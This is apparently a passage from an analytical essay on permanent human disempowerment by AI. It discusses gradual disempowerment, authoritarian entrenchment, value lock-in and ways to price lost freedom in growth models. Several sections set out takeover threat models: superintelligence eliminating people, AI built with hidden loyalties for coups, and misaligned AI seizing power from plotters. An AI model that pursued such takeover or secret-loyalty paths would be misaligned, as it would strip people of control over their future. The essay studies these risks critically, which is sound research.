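People who lost influence might not know whether the loss was permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore treat the level of human influence and the chance of avoiding a permanent loss as separate quantities.

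*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines humanity's control as the collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future. Humanity has never had a central authority or an agreed set of goals, but people exercise this capacity, often badly, through markets, institutions and the spread of ideas. If a few people used obedient AI to keep it for themselves, most people would be powerless, but humanity would not have lost control to AI.

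### Milder and more severe forms

In the milder form of permanent disempowerment, people run their own affairs but have no say in the wider future. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) describes an economy in which AI systems own capital and manage their own earnings. Companies might give them this authority to gain market share, or the systems might take it by force. As long as the AI respects human property, people and AI both accumulate capital. But the AI economy grows faster, so its share of all capital approaches 100%.

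Suppose people own 99% of capital at first and their capital grows by 2% a year, while AI-owned capital grows by 20%. AI would own half of all capital after about 28 years and 97% after 50. By then, people would be 2.7 times as rich as at the start, about as rich as ordinary growth would have made them without AI.

In the more severe form, AI systems also shape how people live, for example by writing the laws or deciding who gets land and energy. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) similarly distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people may keep a lot of wealth while their share of economic and political influence shrinks. Under absolute disempowerment, they may struggle to afford food or housing in a rich economy because AI systems outbid them for scarce resources. Or people may depend on AI systems for food and housing but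 have no influence over those systems.

The milder form may not last. Growiec and colleagues point out that two economies on one planet could come into conflict over energy, land or minerals, and that sufficiently capable AI might then ignore human property rights.

### How institutions could stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control gradually, even if no AI ever planned to seize power. In their account, economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These institutions have also depended on people to work, pay taxes, fight wars and pass on ideas, so neglecting human needs too badly would have weakened them.

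In the United States, workers receive about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of it. Companies mostly produce what people want because people earn the money to pay for it. If AI does the work, less of that money will reach ordinary consumers. Companies that insist on human decisions will also be slower than their competitors and may go out of business. Expecting automation can itself speed it up, because employers and workers have less reason to invest in skills that AI may soon replace.

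Governments have depended on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite the political sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence helped make states more responsive to their people. Some governments that live off oil revenue need their citizens' taxes less and can use the oil money to keep elites and the army loyal. AI could provide a state with revenue and also do the work of human police and soldiers, who can refuse orders. The comparison with oil is not conclusive, though, because Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

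Ideas and customs have also needed people to spread them, so those that ruined their communities tended to disappear. If AI systems create and pass on much of culture, harmful ideas could survive without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the early and fairly harmless example of Sydney, a moody character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in 2023. Users' posts and news stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' AI.

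Using one institution to correct another can just move the problem. If a government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income, citizens depend on the state instead of funding it. Redistribution would then solve the economic problem but leave people relying on a government with less reason to listen to them. Meanwhile, AI companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could become effectively irreversible because each loss makes the others harder to resist.

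They suggest ways to measure it, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, but collect no data. Some recent studies test single steps. Growiec and colleagues cite Minniti and colleagues (2025), who found that AI development lowers labour's share of income across European regions. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes a controlled study by Nozawa and colleagues (2026) of children and robots at home. The robots could not speak, but the children bonded with them within days and turned to them for comfort when separated from their mothers. These findings make it more plausible that AI will reduce workers' incomes and that people will become attached to it. Neither study shows that people have lost political power, or that they could not win it back.

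### A slow path can end in different ways

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. An accumulative risk comes from smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

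Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible. Attackers use networks of hacked household devices to target power grids. Society might cope with any one of these problems, but together they make it fragile.

Kulveit and colleagues also describe a slow process, but theirs need not end in collapse. The economy could keep growing and public services could work well while people lost control of both. The speed of a catastrophe doesn't determine whether people survive it. A sudden AI takeover could leave people alive but powerless. The AI researcher Andrew Critch fears a slow path to extinction, in which automated industries eventually sustain themselves without people and then destroy the conditions that people need to live.

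In Jones's adoption model, all the danger comes at the moment of adoption. This suits a decisive risk, but an accumulative risk depends on how widely society uses AI and how it responds to early damage. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh similarly argues that the philosophical framework in *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) leaves out accumulative risk, and that including this risk would require a more complicated model. The framework rests on two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity.

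### Would people resist?

Jedlička objects that these gradual scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the ways people push back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may be better able to organise than the machine-breakers were. Countries also differ in their laws and politics, so Jedlička expects AI to spread at different speeds and meet different kinds of opposition. Fear of powerful AI could even cause an upheaval that changes or stops its development before it arrives.

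This is a fair criticism of the prediction by Kulveit and colleagues that disempowerment would be "global and permanent". They say little about revolt, except to argue that AI would help governments predict and suppress it. But resistance only works if people have some leverage. The screenwriters could strike effectively because studios still needed scripts, while the textile workers failed to stop the power loom even though employers still needed labour. If AI removes the need for human work, people will have to resist successfully before then. Jedlička accepts that some paths may still lead to disempowerment, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order.

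Differences between countries may not be enough to prevent a permanent loss of control. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries limit AI to keep people in charge, the most powerful economies could be those whose citizens have the least control. Resistance makes a smooth decline less likely but violent conflict more likely, and a model with two outcomes leaves out that conflict too.

### Would obedient AI keep people in control?

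People might keep control if AI does what voters and its owners want. *How to Count AIs* (2026), an article about legal responsibility for AI agents, accepts that AIs may come to control a large part of the economy. But it argues that humans will still be able to vote and regulate AI, and that a company's owners will not want an AI to spend the company's assets on the AI's own goals.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that every AI could follow its instructions while society drifted away from what people want. Suppose each company tells its AI to maximise profits and to lobby against regulation. Each owner gains, but together they may weaken the institutions that protect them all. Owning capital may not be enough to keep power. The AI researcher Beren Millidge compares today's owners with England's landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting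 from a strong position. Voting would also matter less if politicians relied on AI to draft laws and explain existing ones.

This reply is convincing for AI that follows narrow instructions. It is less convincing for AI that serves people's broader interests, because such AI could warn people where their choices were leading and help them reach agreements with each other. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates that would represent people in this way. Whether these delegates would help depends partly on whether companies will build them, and people will use them, when AI with narrower goals is more profitable.

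### Would a takeover leave any survivors?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, prominent advocates of halting the development of superintelligence, doubt that people could survive a takeover. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Even if it did not hate people, they argue, it would have other uses for the Earth's matter and energy and a reason to stop humans from building a rival. *The Economics of p(doom)* similarly argues that an AI pursuing almost any goal could use more and more energy, while the supply is limited and people need some of it to live.

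One reply is that a superintelligence would give up very few resources by sparing people. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that could expand into space would have plenty of energy elsewhere. Yudkowsky answered in a 2024 essay that a billionaire will not give a stranger $77 just because it is less than a billionth of his fortune. The AI would still need a reason to spare people. It might have one if training had made it care slightly about humans, or if it expected to gain something by keeping them alive, but nobody knows how likely either is.

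The argument is strongest for AI that does not need people. An AI that still needed human technicians to maintain its data centres would have a practical reason to keep them alive, at least until robots could replace them.

People who permanently lose control could also go extinct soon afterward. With Jones's combined discount rate of 2% a year, a 1% annual risk of extinction after the loss of control would remove a third of the value of the survivors' future, and a 20% annual risk would remove 91%. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a two-outcome model is nearly correct about takeovers by superintelligence, but it could still be wrong about a gradual loss of control to weaker AI.

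### Adding human influence to a growth model

Welfare in *The Economics of p(doom)* depends only on consumption and survival. To represent permanent disempowerment, a growth model needs a state variable for human influence, a quantity that carries over from one year to the next, as capital does. It also needs a rate at which people lose influence and a probability that they recover it.

Some existing models have part of this:

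- *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) defines human economic power as the share of all labour income that goes to humans. It assumes that human wages fall exponentially as AI does more of the work, and it does not include any recovery.
- In the dual economy that Growiec and colleagues describe, the state variable is the share of capital that AI owns. They argue that it approaches 100%, but they do not say how fast.
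- Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models one person's reliance on AI instead of a whole society's.
- *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models human capability and the amount of work that people delegate to AI.

Oberman's state variable is the share of a person's behaviour that follows the AI's advice. If x is that share, b is the strength with which the AI's messages build reliance, and f is the rate at which reliance fades, next period's share is

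(1 − f) · x + b · (1 − x).

With b at 10% and f at 5%, reliance settles at two thirds. If the AI stops encouraging reliance, it fades towards zero, so this equation alone cannot produce a permanent loss of control.

*The enrichment paradox* allows for a permanent loss of control. In the strict version of its model, human capability that falls to zero stays there. In a second version, people can relearn lost skills, but very slowly, and not at all if they have delegated everything to AI. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds an economic reason why a loss might be permanent. Beyond a certain point, rebuilding human expertise could cost so much that institutions would always choose to keep using AI.

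A simple extension of Jones's model shows how much recovery can matter. Suppose society loses control of AI at a rate λ of 0.5% a year. People can then regain control at a rate μ, but the loss becomes permanent at a rate κ of 5% a year. Once they have regained control, they keep it. Life without control is worth a fraction v of shared prosperity, here 0.5 purely for illustration, and the combined discount rate r is 2%. If welfare is otherwise constant, the extinction-equivalent probability is

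λ/(r + λ) · (1 − v) · (r + κ)/(r + κ + μ).

The first factor is the chance of losing control, discounted for how late the loss may come, and equals 20% in this example. The last factor reduces the harm to allow for recovery. Jones's cutoff of 7.1% for infinite consumption with γ = 2 is a suitable comparison, because utility is then constant at its maximum.

| Recovery rate per year (μ) | Chance of recovery after a loss | Extinction-equivalent probability | Is AI worth developing if nobody risks extinction? |
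|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 10.0% | No |
| 2% | 29% | 7.8% | No |
| 5% | 50% | 5.8% | Yes |
| 20% | 80% | 2.6% | Yes |

The decision changes when the recovery rate reaches about 2.8% a year. Society could raise that rate by continuing to train officials and engineers who can take over from AI. In this example, raising it from 2% to 5% would be worth about as much as removing a 2% risk of extinction.

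## Could AI make one regime or one set of values permanent?

Training people to take over from AI would not help if the AI still obeyed humans, but only a few of them. That small group could use the AI to rule everyone else, which would be authoritarian entrenchment if the usual ways of losing power no longer worked. A society could also build AI systems to enforce its present values, which would be value lock-in if those values then governed the future and nobody could revise them.

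A regime can become permanent without its values becoming permanent, and vice versa. A dictator whom nobody can remove may still change his views, and a group of democracies could lock in shared values. A two-outcome model will usually count both cases as prosperity.

### How regimes have fallen

The economist Bryan Caplan studied how long totalitarian governments can last in "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). These governments try to control almost every part of life, and they killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that most of them lasted only a few decades. Caplan thinks they could have lasted much longer.

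Nazi Germany fell only because it lost a war. Stalin and Mao held power very securely until they died, even while millions of people starved. Caplan argues that their successors chose to relax the terror partly because officials could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can cut off contact with such countries, but it then stops learning from them and may become too weak to defend itself.

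| Way of losing power | Example | How AI could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Succession | Mao died in 1976, and Deng Xiaoping soon changed course | AI could keep carrying out a dead ruler's wishes or help the ruler live much longer |
| Defection | Romania's army turned against Nicolae Ceaușescu in 1989 | Robots and AI officials could replace people who might refuse orders |
| Revolt | Mass protests and strikes brought down the Shah of Iran in 1979 | Surveillance could identify organisers before a protest grew |
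| Foreign defeat | The Allies defeated Nazi Germany in 1945 | A lead in AI could give one state a lasting military advantage |

Closing some of these routes prolongs a regime but does not make it permanent. If each of the four routes has a 1% chance of ending the regime in any year, the total risk is about 4% a year and the regime lasts 25 years on average. Closing one route raises that average to 33 years, and closing three raises it to 100.

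### Facial recognition and protest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) measured how AI affects the risk of revolt. It combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of about three million government contracts, including about 28,000 public-security contracts with facial-recognition companies.

When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies), local police purchases of the technology rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

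It was harder to find out whether the technology worked, because places that expect unrest buy more of it. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but which the police cannot control. Weather that favoured protest increased unrest less where the police had already bought more AI. One standard deviation more police AI cut the weather's effect by a quarter, and a similar increase in AI combined with high-resolution cameras cut it by half. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, which suggests that the reduction came from police use of AI and not simply from better-run local government.

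The police contracts also helped the companies. Within two years of a first contract that followed unrest, a company had released about ten more software products, an increase of 49%, and some of these were for commercial customers. Companies also became three times as likely to begin exporting. Repression thus supported further innovation, which could in turn strengthen the government.

The study doesn't show that AI keeps the Chinese government in power, and Beraja and colleagues reject that reading. The police also chose where to buy AI, so other differences between places could explain part of the result. The data on unrest end in 2020, before today's language models, which could let a government read far more of what its citizens write.

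Caplan's account suggests that suppressing protest may not prolong a regime much. After Stalin, Soviet leaders kept the country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, without AI. Caplan thinks secret sceptics inside the ruling party are a greater danger to such regimes, and he worries that brain scans could one day expose them. AI that monitored officials as closely as the public might also expose them.

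### Coups that need very few people

Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials to obey them, and so have people plotting to seize power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe three ways AI could remove this check:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them personally.
- Someone involved in building an AI could give it a secret loyalty that is hard for others to detect.
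- A few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

Beraja and colleagues found a small shift in this direction. Chinese police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and more of the new recruits went to desk jobs.

Davidson and his co-authors recommend building AI that refuses to help with coups, testing it for secret loyalties and giving several groups access to the most capable systems. These safeguards will work only if the head of a company or government cannot remove them without anyone else's agreement.

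In an online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, a reader argued that anyone attempting such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power, because the plotters would have to trust the AI with great power when they could not easily use other people to control it. If the reader is right, some of the probability that forecasters assign to dictatorship belongs to loss of control to AI instead.

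### Would the regime outlive its ruler and its rivals?

Caplan considers succession the main weakness of totalitarian rule. He thinks Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power if medicine had kept them healthy. But *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg, who found that ending ageing would extend the average dictator's rule by only four years. Most dictators evidently lose power for reasons other than ageing, though the average includes many who were never as secure as Stalin.

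A dictator who ruled one country securely would still have foreign rivals. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a lasting totalitarian regime would first have to dominate a large part of the world. It would then have to eliminate foreign competition and resistance at home, and prevent political and social change. No totalitarian state has come close to doing this.

Bostrom has suggested that a country with a breakthrough in AI might subjugate all the others. Caplan doubts that any country could keep such a breakthrough to itself for long enough to do this, because modern communications would spread it. A one-year lead would matter little if AI improved slowly, but it might be decisive if AI greatly accelerated its own development.

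Caplan is more worried about a world government that begins democratically and later becomes totalitarian, because it would have no freer neighbours to put pressure on it. When he summarised his argument on Econlib (2005), a reader suggested ancient Egypt as an example of how long a state can last without outside pressure. Egypt's form of rule lasted for thousands of years, but its dynasties rose and fell, and its pharaohs could not watch every village.

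Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance of a totalitarian world government arising within a thousand years and lasting for at least a thousand more. His figure was 0.1% if the number of countries did not fall and 25% if it fell to one.

Uniting the world to prevent other catastrophes would therefore involve the same kind of trade-off as merging all AI development into one project. If unification raised the chance of lasting totalitarianism by 25 percentage points, and life under it were worth half as much as shared prosperity, unification would have to reduce extinction risk by more than 12.5 points to be worthwhile. Bostrom raised the opposite possibility, that a democratic world government might protect against totalitarianism better than today's divided world does.

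### Would secure rulers look after their people?

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that powerful people would lose their reasons to invest in everyone else. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they compare AI with oil, but they focus on what the owners of AI would gain from spending on the public. A government that depends on taxes benefits from good schools and hospitals, because healthy and educated workers earn more and pay more tax. A government that gets its revenue from AI would not get that return.

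In an earlier version of the argument, Drago wrote that advanced AI is more like coal or oil than like the plough, because only very wealthy organisations can develop it and a few of them would control it. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explores a similar case, in which AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. He considers this outcome unlikely but severe, and thinks AI might instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

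One objection, from the online discussion of *The Intelligence Curse*, is that AI able to automate the whole economy would already be dangerously capable, and its owners' incentives would hardly matter if they could not control it. This objection no longer applies if developers solve the control problem, which is the situation that worries Drago and Laine.

There are also doubts about the usual explanation of why oil-rich countries do badly. Norway's history suggests that the comparison with oil is better evidence that AI could entrench a dictatorship than that it would destroy a democracy.

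Rulers may have motives other than revenue. In a vastly richer economy, they could keep everyone comfortable at little cost to themselves. Drago and Laine's argument allows for this, but it implies that people's welfare would depend on their rulers' goodwill.

### How AI could preserve a set of values

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI could keep a chosen set of values in force for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue only that this lock-in would be feasible, and discuss its likelihood briefly.

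An institution that wanted to lock in its values would first have to record them in detail. People who write a constitution cannot tell later generations what they would have thought about new problems. An AI could study the founders' views at length, and the institution could consult a stored copy of that AI whenever a difficult case arose. The institution could also correct errors in its stored data by comparing copies. If each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about once in 3,400 cases, and the majority of five about once in 100,000.

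The institution would also need AI that faithfully pursued the recorded values. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this, but Finnveden and his co-authors think lock-in requires solving only an easier version of the problem, because AI of roughly human ability would be enough and an institution without rivals could run slow, expensive checks. If even this proved too hard, they expect misaligned AI would end up ruling the world.

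AI systems might still change their goals as they learned. To prevent this, the institution could regularly restart them from an earlier version, have trusted versions supervise the others and require several systems to agree on important decisions. If an argument kept changing the systems' values, the institution could stop them from considering it.

Finally, the institution would have to survive disasters and opponents. If it kept copies of its AI and records all over the world, only a global disaster could destroy it, and natural disasters on that scale are very rare. To guard against human opponents, it could assign an AI to watch each person constantly. In 2022, computing hardware roughly as powerful as a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent, or $88,000 a year for each person watched. The price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, so ten years later the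 yearly cost per person could be between $300 and $15,000.

The institution could build this protection gradually, using a few decades of stability to prepare for the next few centuries. Suppose its risk of collapse starts at 5% a year and halves every 20 years. It then has a 24% chance of lasting forever, even though the risk never reaches zero.

### Drift, competition and error

Copies of an AI can correct each other only if they fail independently. A hardware fault usually affects one machine, but a flaw in the AI's reasoning affects every copy. For example, if new information gradually changed what an AI understood by "freedom", copies that learned the same information might change together. Finnveden and his co-authors admit that they cannot rule out every source of drift, but they think an institution could probably eliminate almost all of it.

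The safest way for an institution to make its values permanent would be to ban new technology and new philosophy, because it would then rarely face a question that its founders had not considered. It might never develop the means to leave the Earth, but it could still last as long as the planet stays habitable.

A ban on new ideas would be dangerous for an institution with rivals, as it was for Caplan's isolated dictatorships. If several powers held different values, those whose values helped them grow or fight could displace the others. Finnveden and his co-authors reply that rivals could jointly build AI systems to enforce a compromise between their values, and give those systems the military power to defend it. Each side would then have to be sure that the others had not made the systems secretly loyal to themselves.

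Some people who take lock-in seriously think the case for it is incomplete. Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI could make this century the most important in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he says lock-in is one of the weakest parts of that argument and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

### Why good intentions are not enough

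Locking in well-meant values could also do great harm, because they may contain mistakes nobody has noticed. For much of history, respected thinkers defended slavery, and most societies denied women political rights. If those societies had been able to enforce their values forever, reformers could never have changed them. People today may be making similar mistakes, perhaps about animals or AI systems that might have feelings.

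Even a good rule can become unclear when circumstances change. Finnveden and his co-authors imagine that an institution might preserve democratic decision-making, among other goals. If people could copy their minds onto computers, the institution would have to decide whether each copy had a vote, and a wrong decision could become as permanent as the rule.

Suppose present values would lead to a future 70% as good as the best possible one. Suppose also that if people remain free to change those values, they have a 60% chance of reaching the best future and a 40% chance of ending up with one only half as good. On average, the future would then be 80% as good as the best one, so locking in present values would lose ten percentage points. But if the chance of reaching the best future were below 40%, locking them in would be better.

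Whether lock-in is harmful therefore depends partly on how much we trust future people to improve on present values. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest a compromise in which an institution could change only through a few approved processes, such as voting and moral reflection. It might also protect some basic human rights permanently. A future locked in too early could still look prosperous, and the philosopher William MacAskill's work on better futures is largely about such hidden losses.

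### How much permanence matters

To include an entrenched regime in a growth model, let λ be the probability that it ends in any year, and r the discount rate. Suppose the regime begins as soon as AI arrives, and people enjoy shared prosperity once it ends. The share of the discounted future that they spend under the regime is

r/(r + λ).

If the regime has a probability q of arising and life under it has relative welfare w, its extinction-equivalent probability is

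q(1 − w) · r/(r + λ).

The next table gives the share for regimes of different lengths.

| Average length of the regime | Yearly chance of ending (λ) | Share of the future at r = 2% | Share of the future at r = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10% | 17% | 1% |
| 50 years | 2% | 50% | 5% |
| 1,000 years | 0.1% | 95% | 50% |
| Permanent | 0% | 100% | 100% |

At a discount rate of 2%, which Jones uses, a regime that lasts 50 years on average is half as bad as a permanent one, and one that lasts a thousand years is almost as bad. At 0.1%, the 50-year regime is only about a twentieth as bad as a permanent one. Ordinary discounting therefore gives little weight to permanence, which is most of what makes lock-in distinctive. Whether a regime could last for millions of years also matters little under ordinary discounting, since one that lasted a few centuries would do almost as much harm.

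A regime's permanence can change the decision about AI when the discount rate is low. The table below applies Jones's formula for infinite consumption with γ = 2 and unchanged mortality. It assumes a 10% chance that AI leads to a regime under which life is worth half as much as it would be under shared prosperity.

| Discount rate (r) | Extinction cutoff (δ*) | Extinction-equivalent probability of a 50-year regime | Extinction-equivalent probability of a permanent regime |
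|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.1% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 1% | 4.8% | 1.7% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 5% |

If AI poses no risk of extinction, it is worth developing at all of these discount rates when the regime is temporary, but only at rates above about 1.1% when the regime is permanent. As the discount rate falls, the harm from a temporary regime shrinks along with the cutoff, but the harm from a permanent one does not.

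These figures assume that no such regime could arise without AI. Brain scans and genetic screening, which also worry Caplan, could help entrench a government with or without AI, and counting that risk would make AI look better by comparison.

Nobody is likely to know in advance whether a new regime will be permanent. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it will last 50 years on average and a 10% chance that it will never end. At a discount rate of 2%, the chance of a permanent regime accounts for 18% of the expected harm. At 0.1%, it accounts for 70%. A planner who gives the distant future that much weight should therefore care more about keeping some way to remove a regime than about shortening regimes that would end anyway.

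## Can a measure based on consumption register the loss of power and freedom?

The examples of entrenched regimes assumed that life under them was worth half as much as shared prosperity. That figure could not have come from Jones's utility formula, which depends only on consumption. With γ = 2, the formula is 7 − 1/c, which gives 6 today and 6.9 if everyone consumes ten times as much. It gives the same figures whether people elect their governments, live under a dictator or have permanently lost control to AI. A rich but powerless humanity therefore scores higher than humanity does today, and the same as a rich humanity that governs itself.

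The formula would register a loss of power that made people poorer, and Jones's full model would register one that shortened their lives. Neither would register a loss of power that left people rich and healthy.

### How much would powerlessness have to cost?

The simplest remedy is to subtract a second term:

u = 7 − 1/c − L,

where L is the utility that people lose each year by having no say over their society's future. If AI multiplies consumption by ten and leaves people powerless, utility is 6.9 − L. The gain disappears when L reaches 0.9, or 15% of today's utility. Someone with an L of 0.9 would give up 47% of today's consumption, or accept a 15% risk of immediate death, to avoid becoming powerless. The break-even loss is 2.3 with log utility and 0.5 with γ = 3.

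This comparison assumes that consumption would stay at today's level without AI. In Jones's adoption model, ordinary growth continues even without it, and AI-driven growth of 10% a year raises total welfare only from 325 to 341.7. Losing L every year lowers total welfare by 50L at his combined discount rate of 2%, so the gain disappears when L is 0.33. The table repeats the calculation for other cases with γ = 2. It assumes that AI is certain to leave people powerless from the start but carries no risk of extinction.

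| What AI brings | Alternative | Break-even loss (L) | Share of today's consumption that someone with this L would give up to avoid powerlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times today's consumption | Today's consumption forever | 0.90 | 47% |
| 10% growth | 2% growth | 0.33 | 25% |
| Infinite consumption | 2% growth | 0.50 | 33% |
| 10% growth, mortality halved | 2% growth | 1.99 | 67% |

People who would not trade their freedom for faster growth might therefore trade it for much longer lives.

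### What people would give up for elections

Surveys offer some evidence on the size of L. Adserà, Arenas and Boix (*The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World*, 2026) asked people in eight countries to choose between imaginary societies. In most of the countries, about 2,000 people took part online. Each person saw eight pairs of societies with seven features set at random, including the person's own income, public safety, health care and whether people elected the government.

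Free elections raised the chance that someone would choose a society by 9 percentage points in China, about 25 in the United States and 49 in Argentina. Adserà and colleagues also estimated how much extra income each person would want to give up elections. The table's second column gives the median for each country, and the last two columns show that median converted into L in two ways.

| Country | Extra income wanted (share of national average) | L if this sum would exactly compensate people | L if every extra dollar is worth as much as the first |
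|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 170% | 0.63 | 1.70 |
| United States | 119% | 0.54 | 1.19 |
| Mexico | 90% | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| South Africa | 80% | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Philippines | 67% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| India (urban) | 46% | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Singapore | 41% | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| China (urban) | 27% | 0.21 | 0.27 |

The last column is closer to how Adserà and colleagues calculated the sums. They divided the effect of elections by the average effect of extra income, but they also found that extra income matters less as people get richer, so the compensation people would need is probably larger than the table shows. With γ = 2, no amount of income could make up for an L above 1. Both conversions treat each country's average income as if it were Jones's American average, which is a rough assumption for the poorer countries.

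On either conversion, the median American would refuse to accept permanent powerlessness in exchange for 10% growth, while the median Chinese respondent would agree to the trade. If AI also halved mortality, the median respondent in all eight countries would accept. If the offer were instead a tenfold rise over today's consumption, whether the median American would accept depends on which conversion is right.

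The survey also supports subtracting a fixed amount of utility for lost power, rather than a percentage of it. Elections affected people's choices about equally whether the imaginary society offered them a high or a low income. Richer people would want more money to give elections up, but only because each extra dollar is worth less to them.

An earlier experiment produced higher estimates than the 2026 survey. *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes* (Adserà, Arenas and Boix, 2023) found that people in Brazil, France and the United States would need roughly triple their income before they preferred a society without free elections. However, the experiment offered incomes of only 0.8 to 1.25 times the national average, so the result extrapolates far beyond the choices people made. The 2026 survey offered incomes up to 2.8 times the average.

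The respondents had nothing at stake when they answered, and the questions were about elections in one country. People might demand more for an irreversible loss of control, or less if AI took over decisions that already seem remote from their lives.

### Evidence from life satisfaction and control

In *Happiness, Economy and Institutions* (2000), the economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer compared life satisfaction among more than 6,000 people in Switzerland, where some cantons let citizens vote directly on many more issues than others. They rated each canton's voting rights from 1 to 6. For each additional point, the share of people who gave their lives the highest possible rating was 2.8 percentage points higher.

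In later work, they compared Swiss citizens with foreign residents, who live under the same policies but cannot vote on them. The association was about three times as large for citizens, which suggests that people value taking part as well as the policies that result. But Dorn and colleagues (2008) found no robust association after allowing for cultural differences between the cantons' language regions. Even if the effect is real, it concerns extra voting rights for people who could already elect their government, so it is limited evidence about losing all influence.

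People also pay for control in private decisions. In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) let participants bet either on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's. The average participant gave up 8% to 15% of expected earnings to keep control of the result. An individual vote gives much less control over an outcome, so this percentage does not directly measure the value of self-government.

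### Measures that include more than consumption

Jones himself helped build a broader measure of welfare. In *Beyond GDP?*, Jones and Klenow (2010) imagine someone who will live as a random member of a country's population. They ask what share of American consumption would make life in the United States equally attractive to that person. The calculation includes leisure, mortality and inequality as well as consumption.

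Average consumption in France was 60% of the American level, but French welfare was 92% of the American level by Jones and Klenow's measure. Longer lives, more leisure and lower inequality each add roughly ten percentage points. Jones and Klenow acknowledge that they leave out any direct benefit from political freedom, public safety or the natural environment.

A powerless but prosperous humanity could score even higher on this broader measure than on consumption alone. If AI did all the work and shared the output equally, people would have long lives, little inequality and almost unlimited leisure. Freedom could be added to the measure in the same way as leisure. With the log utility that Jones and Klenow use, a loss of freedom worth 0.5 units of utility a year would cut the score of a country with American life expectancy by 39%.

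They also apply one utility function to everyone, a limitation they discuss in *Appendix for "Beyond GDP?"* (2016). This would be a serious problem if the measure included a term for freedom. In the 2026 survey, differences between countries accounted for over half of the explained variation in the value of elections, compared with about a quarter for income and safety.

The economist Marc Fleurbaey has developed a measure that lets people's values differ. It first sets a reference condition, such as good health or full political rights. A person's equivalent income is the income that, combined with the reference condition, they would consider exactly as good as their actual life. For someone who consumes ten times today's average but has no power, equivalent consumption is

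1 / (0.1 + L).

Calculated from the last column of the survey table, it is 2.7 times today's average for the median Chinese respondent and 0.78 times for the median American, so the same future would make the Chinese respondent much better off and the American worse off.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued for measuring what people are able to do and be, which he called their capabilities, rather than their consumption or satisfaction. In one of his examples, a person who is fasting may eat as little as a person who is starving, but only the first could choose to eat. Similarly, two people might have identical homes, food and entertainment, even though one chose them and the other must take whatever an AI provides.

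Sen deliberately did not fix a list of capabilities or their weights, so his approach does not produce a single extinction cutoff. A modeller could instead set a minimum standard, such as rejecting any policy with more than a 1% chance of permanent disempowerment, and apply Jones's cutoff to the remaining policies. This avoids valuing freedom in terms of consumption, but someone still has to choose the threshold.

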